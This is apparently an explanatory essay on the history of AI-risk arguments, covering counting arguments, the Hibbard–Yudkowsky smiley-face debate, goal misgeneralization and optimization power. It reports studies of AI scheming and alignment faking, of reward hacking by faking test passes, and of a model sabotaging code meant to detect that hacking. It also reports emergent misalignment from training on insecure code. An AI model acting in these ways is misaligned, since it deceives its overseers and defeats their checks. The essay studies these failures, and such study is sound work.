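So a very intelligent system with terrible goals is possible. In 2012 Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, the orthogonality thesis. He pictured intelligence and final goals as perpendicular, or orthogonal, axes along which agents can vary freely, so nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any goal.

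The case for near-certain doom needs a much stronger conclusion, that most of the superintelligences people might actually build would have bad goals. Counting possible minds can't establish this without explaining why builders end up with one mind rather than another. A commenter signing as "Unknown" raised this problem in 2008, under *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. Unknown wrote that even if the space of minds is completely arbitrary, people won't program something arbitrary. In Unknown's view, they will give an AI assumptions and ways of arguing they find acceptable, and it will reach conclusions they find acceptable too.

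Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose there are a million possible goals and only 10 are good. If every goal is equally likely, the chance of a good one is 1 in 100,000. Now suppose the way people build AI makes each good goal ten million times as likely as each bad one. If each bad goal has a weight of 1, the good goals have a total weight of 100 million and the bad ones just under a million. The chance of a good goal is then about 99 percent, even though there are as many bad goals as before.

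Selection can also make a bad machine more likely. Machines that torture simulated people must be a minute fraction of all possible minds, so a random draw would almost never produce one, but a later reader pointed out that someone trying to build a friendly machine could produce one through a small mistake.

### Counting arguments and neural networks

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) is the most detailed attack on the inference that an AI will probably have a certain kind of goal because there are many possible goals of that kind. It responds to an argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while planning to gain power. According to this argument, which the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had set out in a report, an honest system needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, but a schemer could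 have almost any goal, because it will behave well until it can get what it wants. There are therefore "more" high-scoring schemers, and other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. A network that has learned a real pattern must give particular answers to new problems, while one that has only memorized its training examples could answer them in any way. By this count there are more memorizing networks, so training should nearly always produce one.

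Their example is four-digit addition, which has 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the pairs. The other 99,999,008 pairs could each be given any of the sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the training data, a number with more than 430 million digits. Hardly any of these functions add even half of the remaining pairs correctly, yet the network generalized to new pairs. Larger networks, which can represent even more bad functions, usually generalize better than small ones.

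Training can also produce networks that generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately rewarded networks for failing on new examples, and got ones that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance elsewhere. Their settings were often close to those of networks that generalize well, but ordinary training avoided them. Belrose and Pope attribute the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes are equally likely unless you have reason to think otherwise. The rule works for dice because people make dice to be fair. If it were applied to every angle at which a die could come to rest, it would predict that dice will often balance on their corners. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

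Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that counting predicts successful generalization if you count the programs that implement each rule. If programs are 20 bits long, a rule that takes 5 bits to specify leaves 15 bits free, so 32,768 programs implement it. A rule that takes 15 bits has only 32. Most programs therefore implement simple rules, which tend to generalize. He thinks the same method still favours bad goals. A system that pursues whatever goal happens to be in its memory takes fewer bits to specify than one that pursues helpfulness in particular, and a capable schemer with any goal would give the right answers in training.

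Byrnes assumes that the system can already deceive over the long term, and he grants that deception is somewhat less likely because it takes extra computation. Another commenter asked what counting the possibilities added once they were weighted by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet you can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

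In a comment on the essay, Carlsmith defended a looser version of the argument. He said that many goals could lead a system to scheme and that he didn't know which goals training favours, so he would be "pretty worried" without a good reason to think it favours honest ones. Matthew Barnett, also commenting, found this argument weak but not worthless, and thought it far too early to put the probability of scheming as low as 0.1 percent.

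Belrose and Pope seem right that the number of possible bad goals is very little evidence of how likely they are. Their parody is less reassuring about scheming itself, because memorization shows up as soon as someone tests a network on new problems, and researchers had years of such failures to learn from. A schemer that behaved well on tests would give them far fewer visible failures to learn from.

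### Is it a creationist argument?

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares this reasoning to the creationist claim that evolution is impossible because so few arrangements of amino acids make a working protein. Creationists calculate the odds of getting the whole protein in one random draw. But natural selection keeps useful changes and builds on them, and working proteins resemble other working proteins. The human proteins for seeing red and green are about 96 percent alike, so evolution could get one by modifying the other. Gyges argues that AI developers also search close to what they already have, because they train AI on human data, towards targets that people choose, and by modifying earlier systems.

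Gyges also claims that counting has been the core of MIRI's case since the 2008 post on mind design space. As evidence, he quotes a 2013 summary in which Yudkowsky warned about a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function, and the 2025 book, which calls an AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" however people train it. Both passages suggest this reading but don't prove it. The 2013 sentence describes what would happen if a utility function were random, and someone could call alignment vanishingly unlikely because of beliefs about training rather than because of counting.

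The comparison has its own weakness. Natural selection finds working proteins because organisms with broken ones die. Training can find good goals in this way only if good and bad goals lead to different behaviour during training, and people who worry about scheming doubt that they do.

Even a purely random choice may have no definite odds. The May 2026 post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If you pick the line's two ends at random on the circle, the chance is 1/3. If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the chance is 1/2. If you pick the line's midpoint at random from inside the circle, the chance is 1/4. A "random" goal likewise has no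 single meaning until someone specifies how the goal is chosen.

A commenter replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any method that didn't build them in. On this view, counting gives only a starting estimate, which the details of training may change enormously. Using numbers he admitted were made up, he put the chance of friendly goals at less than 1 in 10^9999 for a random network, about 20 percent after training on human text, and perhaps 50 percent after further training. The post's author answered that very few of the possible genomes for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that just as easily produces AIs that don't kill people.

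### Would a machine that learns its goal become ethical?

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) offers a reason to think that one large class of superintelligences, those that have to learn a complicated goal, would turn out well. His argument concerns only that class, so he can accept that no argument persuades every possible mind.

Petersen begins with an AI whose job is to make as many paperclips as possible. That description leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that can never hold paper because the AI has turned all the paper into paperclips. No programmer could settle every such question beforehand, so the AI must learn what its final goal is. This seems impossible, because the AI needs a standard for judging whether it has the right goal, and meeting that standard then seems to be its real goal. Petersen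 answers that the AI can adjust its goals and beliefs until they fit together, as people do when they work out what they really want. He thinks this standard, coherence, is too formal to be a goal in itself.

Coherence also has to hold over time. Petersen uses the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. To save money on anaesthetic, she books painful surgery for a Tuesday. She knows that when the day comes she will care about the pain and try to cancel, so she hires thugs to drag her there. A coherent AI would avoid this kind of conflict with its future selves by treating them as partners in one project.

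But software can copy, split and merge, so an AI would find no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Petersen thinks it would likewise see its designers as earlier participants in its project, and their aims would help to settle its own. It could then work out that they wanted *useful* paperclips. The designers' goals are connected to other people's, so the AI would end up looking for a coherent policy that took everyone's goals into account. He says this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

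The step from designers to goals looks weakest. An AI could know exactly what its makers intended and treat this as merely a fact about its history. Humans know that natural selection shaped them to reproduce, and few take that as a reason to have as many children as possible. Petersen could answer that natural selection has no intentions, but people also know what their parents hoped for them and often choose something else. Coherence also doesn't determine whose goals an AI should include. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

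He also admits that the argument fails for an AI with a goal simple enough to write down, such as making objects of one exact alloy, shape and size. He gives about a 30 percent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. Catastrophe could still be likely, but anyone who accepted that figure couldn't put the chance of doom above about 70 percent.

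## August 2008: Why labelled examples might not convey a concept

If nobody can write out everything people value, a machine might still learn it from examples, much as children learn what a dog is without a definition. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed something like this in 2001. In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky used the proposal to explain why he thought examples wouldn't be enough.

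### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, expected intelligent machines within about 100 years and far more intelligent ones soon afterwards. He didn't trust rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine could look for loopholes. He wanted to shape the machines' motives instead, so that their "primary, innate emotion is unconditional love for all humans". Builders would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness rewarded them and human unhappiness punished them.

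The column is more careful than this passage suggests on its own. Hibbard warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because the machine might raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children and gives the most attention to the child who needs it most. He also wanted the machines to predict future happiness, health and wealth, and to have no interests of their own.

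Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that a happiness drug or "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine. Hibbard replied that only a crude stimulus-response device would behave like that. A baby, he argued, begins by valuing touch, milk and smiles, and as its mind develops it connects these to a rich set of values about its mother. An intelligent machine would likewise learn that happiness goes with family, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

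In a draft book chapter in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard protested that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, and that molecular smiley faces would certainly not fool it. "You should not assume such a poor implementation of my idea," he wrote. He also complained that Yudkowsky was attacking an old version, since in 2004 he had replaced the hard-wired recognizer with one that would keep learning from whether people agreed with it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that the scenario contradicted itself because it needed an AI clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

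### What the examples leave open

Yudkowsky answered in 2008 that telling two pictures apart is different from sorting them. Any program can check whether two pictures have the same pixels, but sorting them into "smile" and "not a smile" takes a rule that the pixels don't contain. An AI could detect every difference between a smiley face and a human face and still count both as smiles. It would not be stupid or confused, because it would be applying its own rule correctly.

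The number of possible rules is enormous. If each pixel in a 256-by-256 image is either black or white, there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. In machine learning, a concept assigns a yes or no to every possible image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts. To single one out by examples alone, a learner would have to see every possible image with its label.

In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, posted earlier in 2008, Yudkowsky had explained the problem with a case small enough to count. Suppose a program has to learn which days are good for tennis. The sky is sunny, cloudy or rainy, the air is warm or cold, the humidity is normal or high, and the wind is strong or weak. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 kinds of day and 2^24 = 16,777,216 ways to divide them into good and bad. The program sees three labelled days:

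- sunny, warm, humid and windy: good
- rainy, cold, humid and windy: bad
- sunny, warm, humid and calm: good

After three labels, 2^21 = 2,097,152 concepts remain possible, and exactly half of them classify any given unseen kind of day as good. If the program treats them all as equally likely, it has learned nothing about the other 21 kinds of day, and further examples will never help it classify a kind it hasn't seen.

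Now suppose the program considers only rules that fix some of the four attributes and ignore the rest, such as "warm and humid, whatever the sky and wind". There are 109 such rules, including one that rejects every day, and the same three examples rule out all but six. The program can now make useful predictions, but it can't learn "sunny or warm", because none of these rules can express it. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some rules to others that fit the same examples. It needs such a bias to generalize, but the wrong one may lead it to generalize in a way nobody wanted.

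To apply this to Hibbard's machine, Yudkowsky imagines one set of pictures that the AI sees in training and another that it meets after becoming superintelligent. Two rules that agree on the whole training set can disagree about the new pictures:

| Pictures | When the AI sees them | Rule the builders want | Another rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three smiles | Training | Smile | Smile |
| Four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car | Training | Not a smile | Not a smile |
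| A fourth smile | Later | Smile | Smile |
| Two frowns, two cats, two galaxies and two nanofactories | Later | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| Two molecular smiley faces | Later | Not a smile | Smile |

The eleven new pictures could be labelled in 2^11 = 2,048 ways, all consistent with the training data. In an earlier version that Yudkowsky sent Hibbard in 2006, the negative examples were animals, boats and a car, so even "any human face" would have fitted. The frowns in the 2008 version rule that out. A labelled smiley face would also rule out the rival in the table, but somebody would have to think of including one.

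Sometimes the labellers themselves haven't decided where the boundary is. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. An AI couldn't learn what to do in her case from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, because nobody labelling the pictures would have needed to think about a patient who was still breathing but had lost much of her brain.

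Hibbard gave a good reply to the point about sorting in a later message in June 2006. He pointed out that people constantly depend on agreeing about classifications, and that they agree well enough to understand each other. An AI rewarded for agreeing with people would learn the same consensus, which plainly excludes molecular smiley faces. Humans face the same astronomical number of possible concepts and usually end up with similar ones, so the important question is how hard it is to give a machine a similar inductive bias.

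Rewarding an AI for matching people's labels also rewards it for matching their mistakes about happiness. The concept "whatever a labeller would call happy" may therefore fit the examples better than "happy", and the two concepts differ whenever the AI can fool the labeller.

### The tank detector

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then classified another 100 photographs perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, however, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

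Yudkowsky warned that he had never found an original source and that the story "might or might not be fact". It probably isn't. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by Gwern Branwen, collects versions going back decades that disagree on most details. Depending on the version, the tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the network detects clouds, shadows, trees or a difference in how the film was developed. In a separate search, described in *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman found a collection of tank images that might have been the source, but he ruled it out because the story was already in print in 1992, in a version that calls it a legend.

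The tank story most likely began with a question from an audience. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, told Yudkowsky in 2013 that about half a century earlier he had attended a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks. He had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. Branwen connects the talk with work at Philco-Ford, where Laveen Kanal and a colleague built a tank recognizer in the early 1960s. Their group removed differences in overall brightness when preparing the images. The Army then classified the final reports, which may be why no published result corrected the rumour.

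Researchers have documented milder versions of the problem. One image classifier recognized 57 percent of cars in the collection it had trained on, but only 36 percent in another collection. Another identified horses by a copyright watermark that appeared on many of the horse photographs. These cases support Yudkowsky's statistical point that success on one kind of data does not guarantee success on another. But the car classifier was not useless on the second collection. Branwen thinks the legend exaggerates this danger, and that people should worry more about AI systems that optimize for the wrong utility function.

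### Faces wired into smiles

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard has a perfect smile detector, which accepts every human expression he would call a smile and nothing else. A weak AI can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work as intended. A superintelligent AI would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing".

Wiring up real faces to smile is a separate failure from making molecular smiley faces, though the essay treats it as more of the same trouble. Molecular smiley faces score well because the detector has the wrong boundary, whereas it correctly classifies the wired-up faces as smiling human faces. The AI has produced those smiles without the happiness that normally causes them, much as the Outcome Pump increased the mother's distance from the building without saving her. Better examples of smiles would correct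 a bad boundary but wouldn't stop an AI from manufacturing smiles.

Hibbard's 2004 revision has the same weakness. Yudkowsky writes that if human agreement defines happiness, the AI could manufacture things that resemble programmers agreeing that hydrogen atoms are happy. A commenter on the essay thought the AI's early good behaviour would also be more deceptive than Yudkowsky suggested. The AI could later make so many smiles that the programmers' own would count for almost nothing, so its main reason to behave well at first would be to trick the programmers into trusting it.

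Hibbard eventually accepted much of this. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) concedes that an AI rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face claim was wrong, but called it moot because he had admitted what he considered the true error. That December, according to the list of his writings in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he won a Singularity Institute prize for a paper on avoiding unintended AI behaviour and became one of the organization's research associates.

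### How well deep networks learned the boundary

Deep learning results support Hibbard on recognition more than the counting argument would suggest. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio, Hardt and colleagues trained a network to sort 50,000 small photographs into ten categories. When they replaced the labels with random ones, the network memorized all 50,000 and did no better than chance on new photographs. With the true labels, the same network got about 86 percent of new photographs right, even without the usual techniques for discouraging memorization. It could have memorized the true labels too, but it generalized, as the network that learned addition did.

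Later research has weakened one of Yudkowsky's comparisons. He asked sarcastically why nobody programmed a chess player by showing a neural network winning and losing sequences of moves, and said people had believed in the 1950s that AI might be that simple. Ruoss, Delétang, Medapati and colleagues came close to doing this in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), training a network on 10 million games in which a strong chess program had scored the possible moves. Without looking ahead, the network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level. The scores gave it far more information than lists of wins and losses would have, but it still learned from examples what a winning move looks like.

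Networks can also get the right answers by using patterns that people don't notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) shows a photograph that a network labelled a panda with 57.7 percent confidence and, after a change too small for a person to see, a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) describes a search for the images that would score highest in a category. The search produced patterns that were meaningless to humans but that networks identified as familiar objects, some with more than 99 percent confidence. These images are the closer match to the molecular smiley faces, because they came from a search for high scores.

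Ilyas, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues gave part of the reason in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered photographs slightly so that an existing network put each one in a randomly chosen category, then relabelled the photographs to match. Most of the new labels were plainly wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified 63 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The alterations contained patterns that people couldn't see but that were genuine evidence of the categories, so a learner had good reason to use them.

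This evidence supports a weaker claim than the one about the smiley faces. A network can learn a rule that works very well on ordinary pictures but differs from the human rule on pictures found by searching hard for a difference. Today's models recognize objects and answer moral questions far better than the essay would lead a reader to expect, but a superintelligence pursuing a learned goal would search very hard, and so might find such differences.

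### Capable agents with the wrong goal

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct throughout training, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which it had to get past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end, dodging the obstacles as skilfully as before.

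In another game, keys were useful only for opening chests, and the training levels had more chests than keys. In levels with plenty of keys, the agent collected more than it could use.

These are failures of the boundary too, but in the agent's goal rather than in a separate detector. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same reward in every training level. The failures also weaken Hibbard's charge of contradiction, since an agent can be very good at getting through levels and still have learned the wrong thing to do there. The agents were small, and putting the coin in a random place in as few as 2 percent of the training levels made the failure much less common. But the researchers knew which two goals to separate. Builders of a superintelligence would have to vary whatever feature it had mistaken for the goal, and they might not know what that feature was.

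Language models can generalize more widely than their trainers expect. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of answers that contained insecure code without disclosing the flaws. The examples contained no moral opinions or life advice. Afterwards the model sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or recommended dangerous things to a user who was bored. It gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on a set of selected questions and about 6 percent on a broader set the researchers had chosen beforehand. The original model gave none on the selected questions. The same code had almost no such effect when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a security class.

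So the model had apparently learned both how to write insecure code and something about why an assistant would write it. The examples fitted both "write insecure code" and "be malicious", and training moved the model partly towards the broader rule. This put the boundary in the wrong place, but the result may also be encouraging, because if one kind of bad conduct brings others with it, good conduct may spread in the same way. Yudkowsky wrote on social media in February 2025 that he wouldn't have predicted the result, and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He thought it suggested that good things were becoming tangled together in the models' preferences.

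### Cheating on the reward

Many language models are now trained in something close to Hibbard's two stages. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they will prefer, and its scores are used to reward the main model. An early experiment with this method failed in a way similar to the wired faces, on a smaller scale. *Learning from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged it from short videos. The robot put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges see depth, which fixed only this particular problem.

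Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the reward is meant to measure. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) studied what else a model learns from reward hacking. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then rewarded it for passing the tests in real training tasks where cheating was possible. One way to cheat was to end the program early with an exit code that meant success, so the system recorded a pass although the tests hadn't run.

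Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. In half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned. Both of the essay's failures appear here. The early exit manufactures a signal, as the wired smiles do, and the spread to sabotage depended on where the model drew the boundary around what it had learned.

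The remedy also separates them. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it kept cheating, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The instruction left the tests just as easy to cheat, but it changed what cheating implied about the model's character, much as the security class had done for insecure code.

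## September and October 2008: Intelligence defined as optimization power

The arguments about pebbles and smiles all concern very intelligent machines, and by September 2008 Yudkowsky expected readers to ask what he meant by "intelligent". *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gave an answer that doesn't depend on consciousness or likeness to a human brain. It began with a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10^29 atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms would make a vehicle, and most of the working vehicles would suit a driver less well than the Corolla. Shuffling the parts of the air conditioner, for instance, would nearly always produce a car without air conditioning. Some other arrangements would be faster or safer, but the designers still had to find one of the very small fraction that work as well as the Corolla, and Yudkowsky proposed to measure how small that fraction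 is.

### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

The measurement needs two things. One is a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from the point of view of whatever is doing the steering. The other is a measure, a rule for saying how large any set of outcomes is. When the outcomes are finite in number, you can simply count them. You then find the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, and take the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal:

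OP(o) = log₂(1 / share of outcomes ranked at least as high as o)

The result is optimization power in bits. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes takes 2 bits, because 2/8 of the outcomes are at least that good, and reaching a one-in-a-million outcome takes about 20. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are good enough, so a random search would need about twice as many tries to find one.

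Suppose a person wants ten cards in one particular order. Ten cards have 3,628,800 orders, so getting the right one takes about 21.8 bits. The figure changes if the ranking or the measure does:

| What the person wants, and what would happen otherwise | Chance of doing as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One exact order; every order equally likely | 1 in 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| The same, but two cards end up exchanged, and all such near misses rank joint second | 46 in 3,628,800 | 16.3 |
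| One particular card on top; the rest don't matter | 1 in 10 | 3.3 |
| One exact order, but the cards would have been in that order half the time anyway | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| One exact order with every card face up; each card equally likely to face either way | 1 in 3,715,891,200 | 31.8 |

The first, third and fourth rows could all describe the same ten cards on the same table. The cards alone don't determine the number of bits, which also depends on what the person wanted and what would have happened without any effort.

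In *Measuring Optimization Power*, posted on 27 October, Yudkowsky connected optimization with thermodynamics. Forcing a switch into the position that saves the world means moving at least one bit of disorder somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. This counts as progress only because nobody cares what happens to the photon. An agent that cared as much about every particle in the universe as about the switch could never improve things overall, because any improvement in one place would make things worse in another.

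He also gave a test for when it is worth talking about goals. A process is optimizing, in this sense, when its outcome is easier to predict than the steps leading to it. Someone playing against Deep Blue can predict that it will win much more easily than they can predict its moves. Billiard balls fail the test because predicting where they will stop requires following every collision.

### Why power was not enough

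A day later Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization. "Cross-domain" excludes specialists. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a human can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue plays chess superbly but can't do anything else. He included "efficient" because of evolution, which produced butterflies but took billions of years and an enormous number of dead organisms. Yudkowsky thought human engineers would produce vastly better results given the same time and number of experiments.

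Hanson objected under the 27 October post that wealth and power also let people achieve things that were unlikely beforehand. One reader answered that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since you can buy a phone that clever engineers designed. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with raw bits. An earlier commenter had worried that, by this standard, amputating a man's limbs would make him less intelligent. Yudkowsky had answered that the man would lose power, and that intelligence lay in how efficiently he used what remained.

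A later commenter raised a harder case, in which the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now steer the world much further than Einstein can, without being any cleverer. If the money counts as a resource, he is using it inefficiently and the definition gives the right answer. But if the only resource is a password of a dozen characters, he looks extremely efficient in almost every domain, because money is useful in almost all of them. So the definition can separate intelligence from wealth only after someone has decided what counts as part of the mind and what counts as a resource.

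Hanson also disliked Yudkowsky's suggestion of dividing optimization power by the resources used. He said an economist would use a production function, which describes how output on a given task varies with each input. Yudkowsky answered in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that this works best for interchangeable goods with market prices. He argued that a new idea has no standard unit, and that its market price only reflects what somebody else has already judged it to be worth. But he conceded that his own division was "handwaving".

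In Yudkowsky's example, one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing steps and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, so dividing bits by steps gives them the same score. But the second mind is probably much better designed, because it used its extra trillion steps to hit a target about a trillion times smaller. A random searcher that doubled its number of tries would gain only about one bit. Yudkowsky accepted that he might have to settle for an incomplete ranking, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and many pairs can't be compared.

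### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg, a computer scientist who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, had collected 71 definitions of intelligence. With Marcus Hutter, in 2007, he had also proposed one of his own, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Yudkowsky quoted it as close to his. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) went further and labelled it the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. But the mathematics is different. Legg and Hutter score an agent π as

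Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could generate with a bounded total reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Simpler environments therefore count for more. One that takes 5 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 15. The LessWrong Wiki traces this weighting to Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

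Legg and Hutter's formula averages over many environments, so it already includes the breadth that Yudkowsky had to add with the word "cross-domain". Its rewards come from the environment, however, and an agent that cared only about making paperclips could score badly while being superb at making them. Optimization power uses the agent's own ranking of outcomes and would give that agent a high score. That makes it the more natural measure for somebody worried about machines with unintended goals, but applying it requires knowing what the agent's goals are.

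Yudkowsky measured ranks rather than utilities because the scale of an agent's utilities is arbitrary. Multiplying them all by five doesn't change the agent's choices, so comparing average utilities between agents would be meaningless. The multiplication also doesn't change the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, so that share can be used as a measure. He also wanted a measure that wasn't confined to the rules of one game. In real life, taking the opponent's queen off the chessboard by hand is a creative solution rather than cheating, and he thought a definition of intelligence should give credit for it.

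### Easy searches and tiny targets

Legg nevertheless thought the measure was wrong. In the comments on the September post, he pointed out that a tiny target in a gigantic space can be trivial to find. If an enormous smooth landscape slopes up to a single peak from every side, a very simple program that always goes uphill will find the top, and the larger the landscape, the higher the program's score in bits. A bigger target in a smaller space may be nearly impossible to find if the slopes are misleading.

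Another commenter, Toby, made the point with two tasks that each require a string of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so only two strings qualify, all zeros or all ones, and producing either takes 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the second, the string must be a sound file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so the song takes fewer bits of optimization, even though a few lines of code can do the first task and the second requires a composer.

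Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because a human sees the short program at once. A searcher who could only submit random strings and be told "yes" or "no" would find it harder than the song. He distinguished the effort a problem seems to take from the power exerted in solving it, and both from the intelligence of the solver. Deep Blue's programmers had to write it only once, but it still has to steer every game it plays.

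That is consistent, but it gives up much of the measure's original purpose, which was to quantify the power of a mind. Legg noted that a simple algorithm on modest hardware can get a massive score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense, and he seems right. The score measures how unusual a result is, which tells us little about what else the system that produced it could do.

Tim Tyler, a regular commenter, complained that the measure also ignored the number of trials and the time taken. By that standard, he said, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search. The argument resumed in 2012 in the comments on *How to measure optimisation power*, a post by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. A defender of the measure pointed out that it uses the outcome actually achieved. If somebody will smash an AI after a year unless it produces something, and it spends the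 year on an exhaustive search, it scores zero. This answers Tyler's objection, but only by scoring a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, and leaving an algorithm by itself without a score.

Dividing the bits by the seconds taken wouldn't help much either. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power* observed that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold wouldn't make it intelligent.

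Armstrong had a different worry, that the measure reflects how hard a solution was to find and not how good it is. An AI whose plan is 10,000 bits harder to find than the best human plan, but barely better, "is not one to fear". One reply was that in such a case there isn't much room for improvement. If half of all plans already achieve 99 percent of what is possible, one bit is enough to reach that level, and another hundred bits can add at most 1 percent. This is a fair defense of the definition, but it supports Armstrong's point about danger. How far a superintelligence could outdo people depends on how much room for improvement there is, which the number of bits doesn't measure.

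### Working out what something wants

This measure takes the preference ordering as given. Hanson noted in September 2008 that any behaviour can be explained as the optimization of some preferences, although he added that this didn't seem to cause much trouble in practice. For example, someone who tossed a coin 30 times could credit the result to a spirit that wanted exactly that sequence, and the spirit would then have exerted 30 bits of optimization power.

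Yudkowsky's solution was to ask whether the goal shortens the description of what happens. Naming the spirit's favourite sequence takes 30 bits, the same as writing down the tosses, so including the spirit doesn't shorten the description. If the same sequence came up ten times running, writing out all the tosses would take 300 bits, but describing the sequence once and adding an instruction to repeat it would take little more than 30. A shorter description still isn't enough to show a goal, because you can say that a coin always lands heads without saying that it wants to. A goal becomes the better explanation when you can keep disturbing a system, can't predict how it will respond, and still know where it will end up.

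A system may also have no consistent ranking. In evolution, one version of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Yudkowsky said that a process going round such a cycle isn't optimizing. A reader, Lara Foster, thought people were often like this. Her example was a bohemian who takes a job for security, finds security boring and longs for his old life. Others replied that this man had been wrong about what he would enjoy, or that his circumstances had changed. A prisoner whose jailer offers food, water or a book every few hours will choose differently each time without being inconsistent.

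### Attempts to repair the measure

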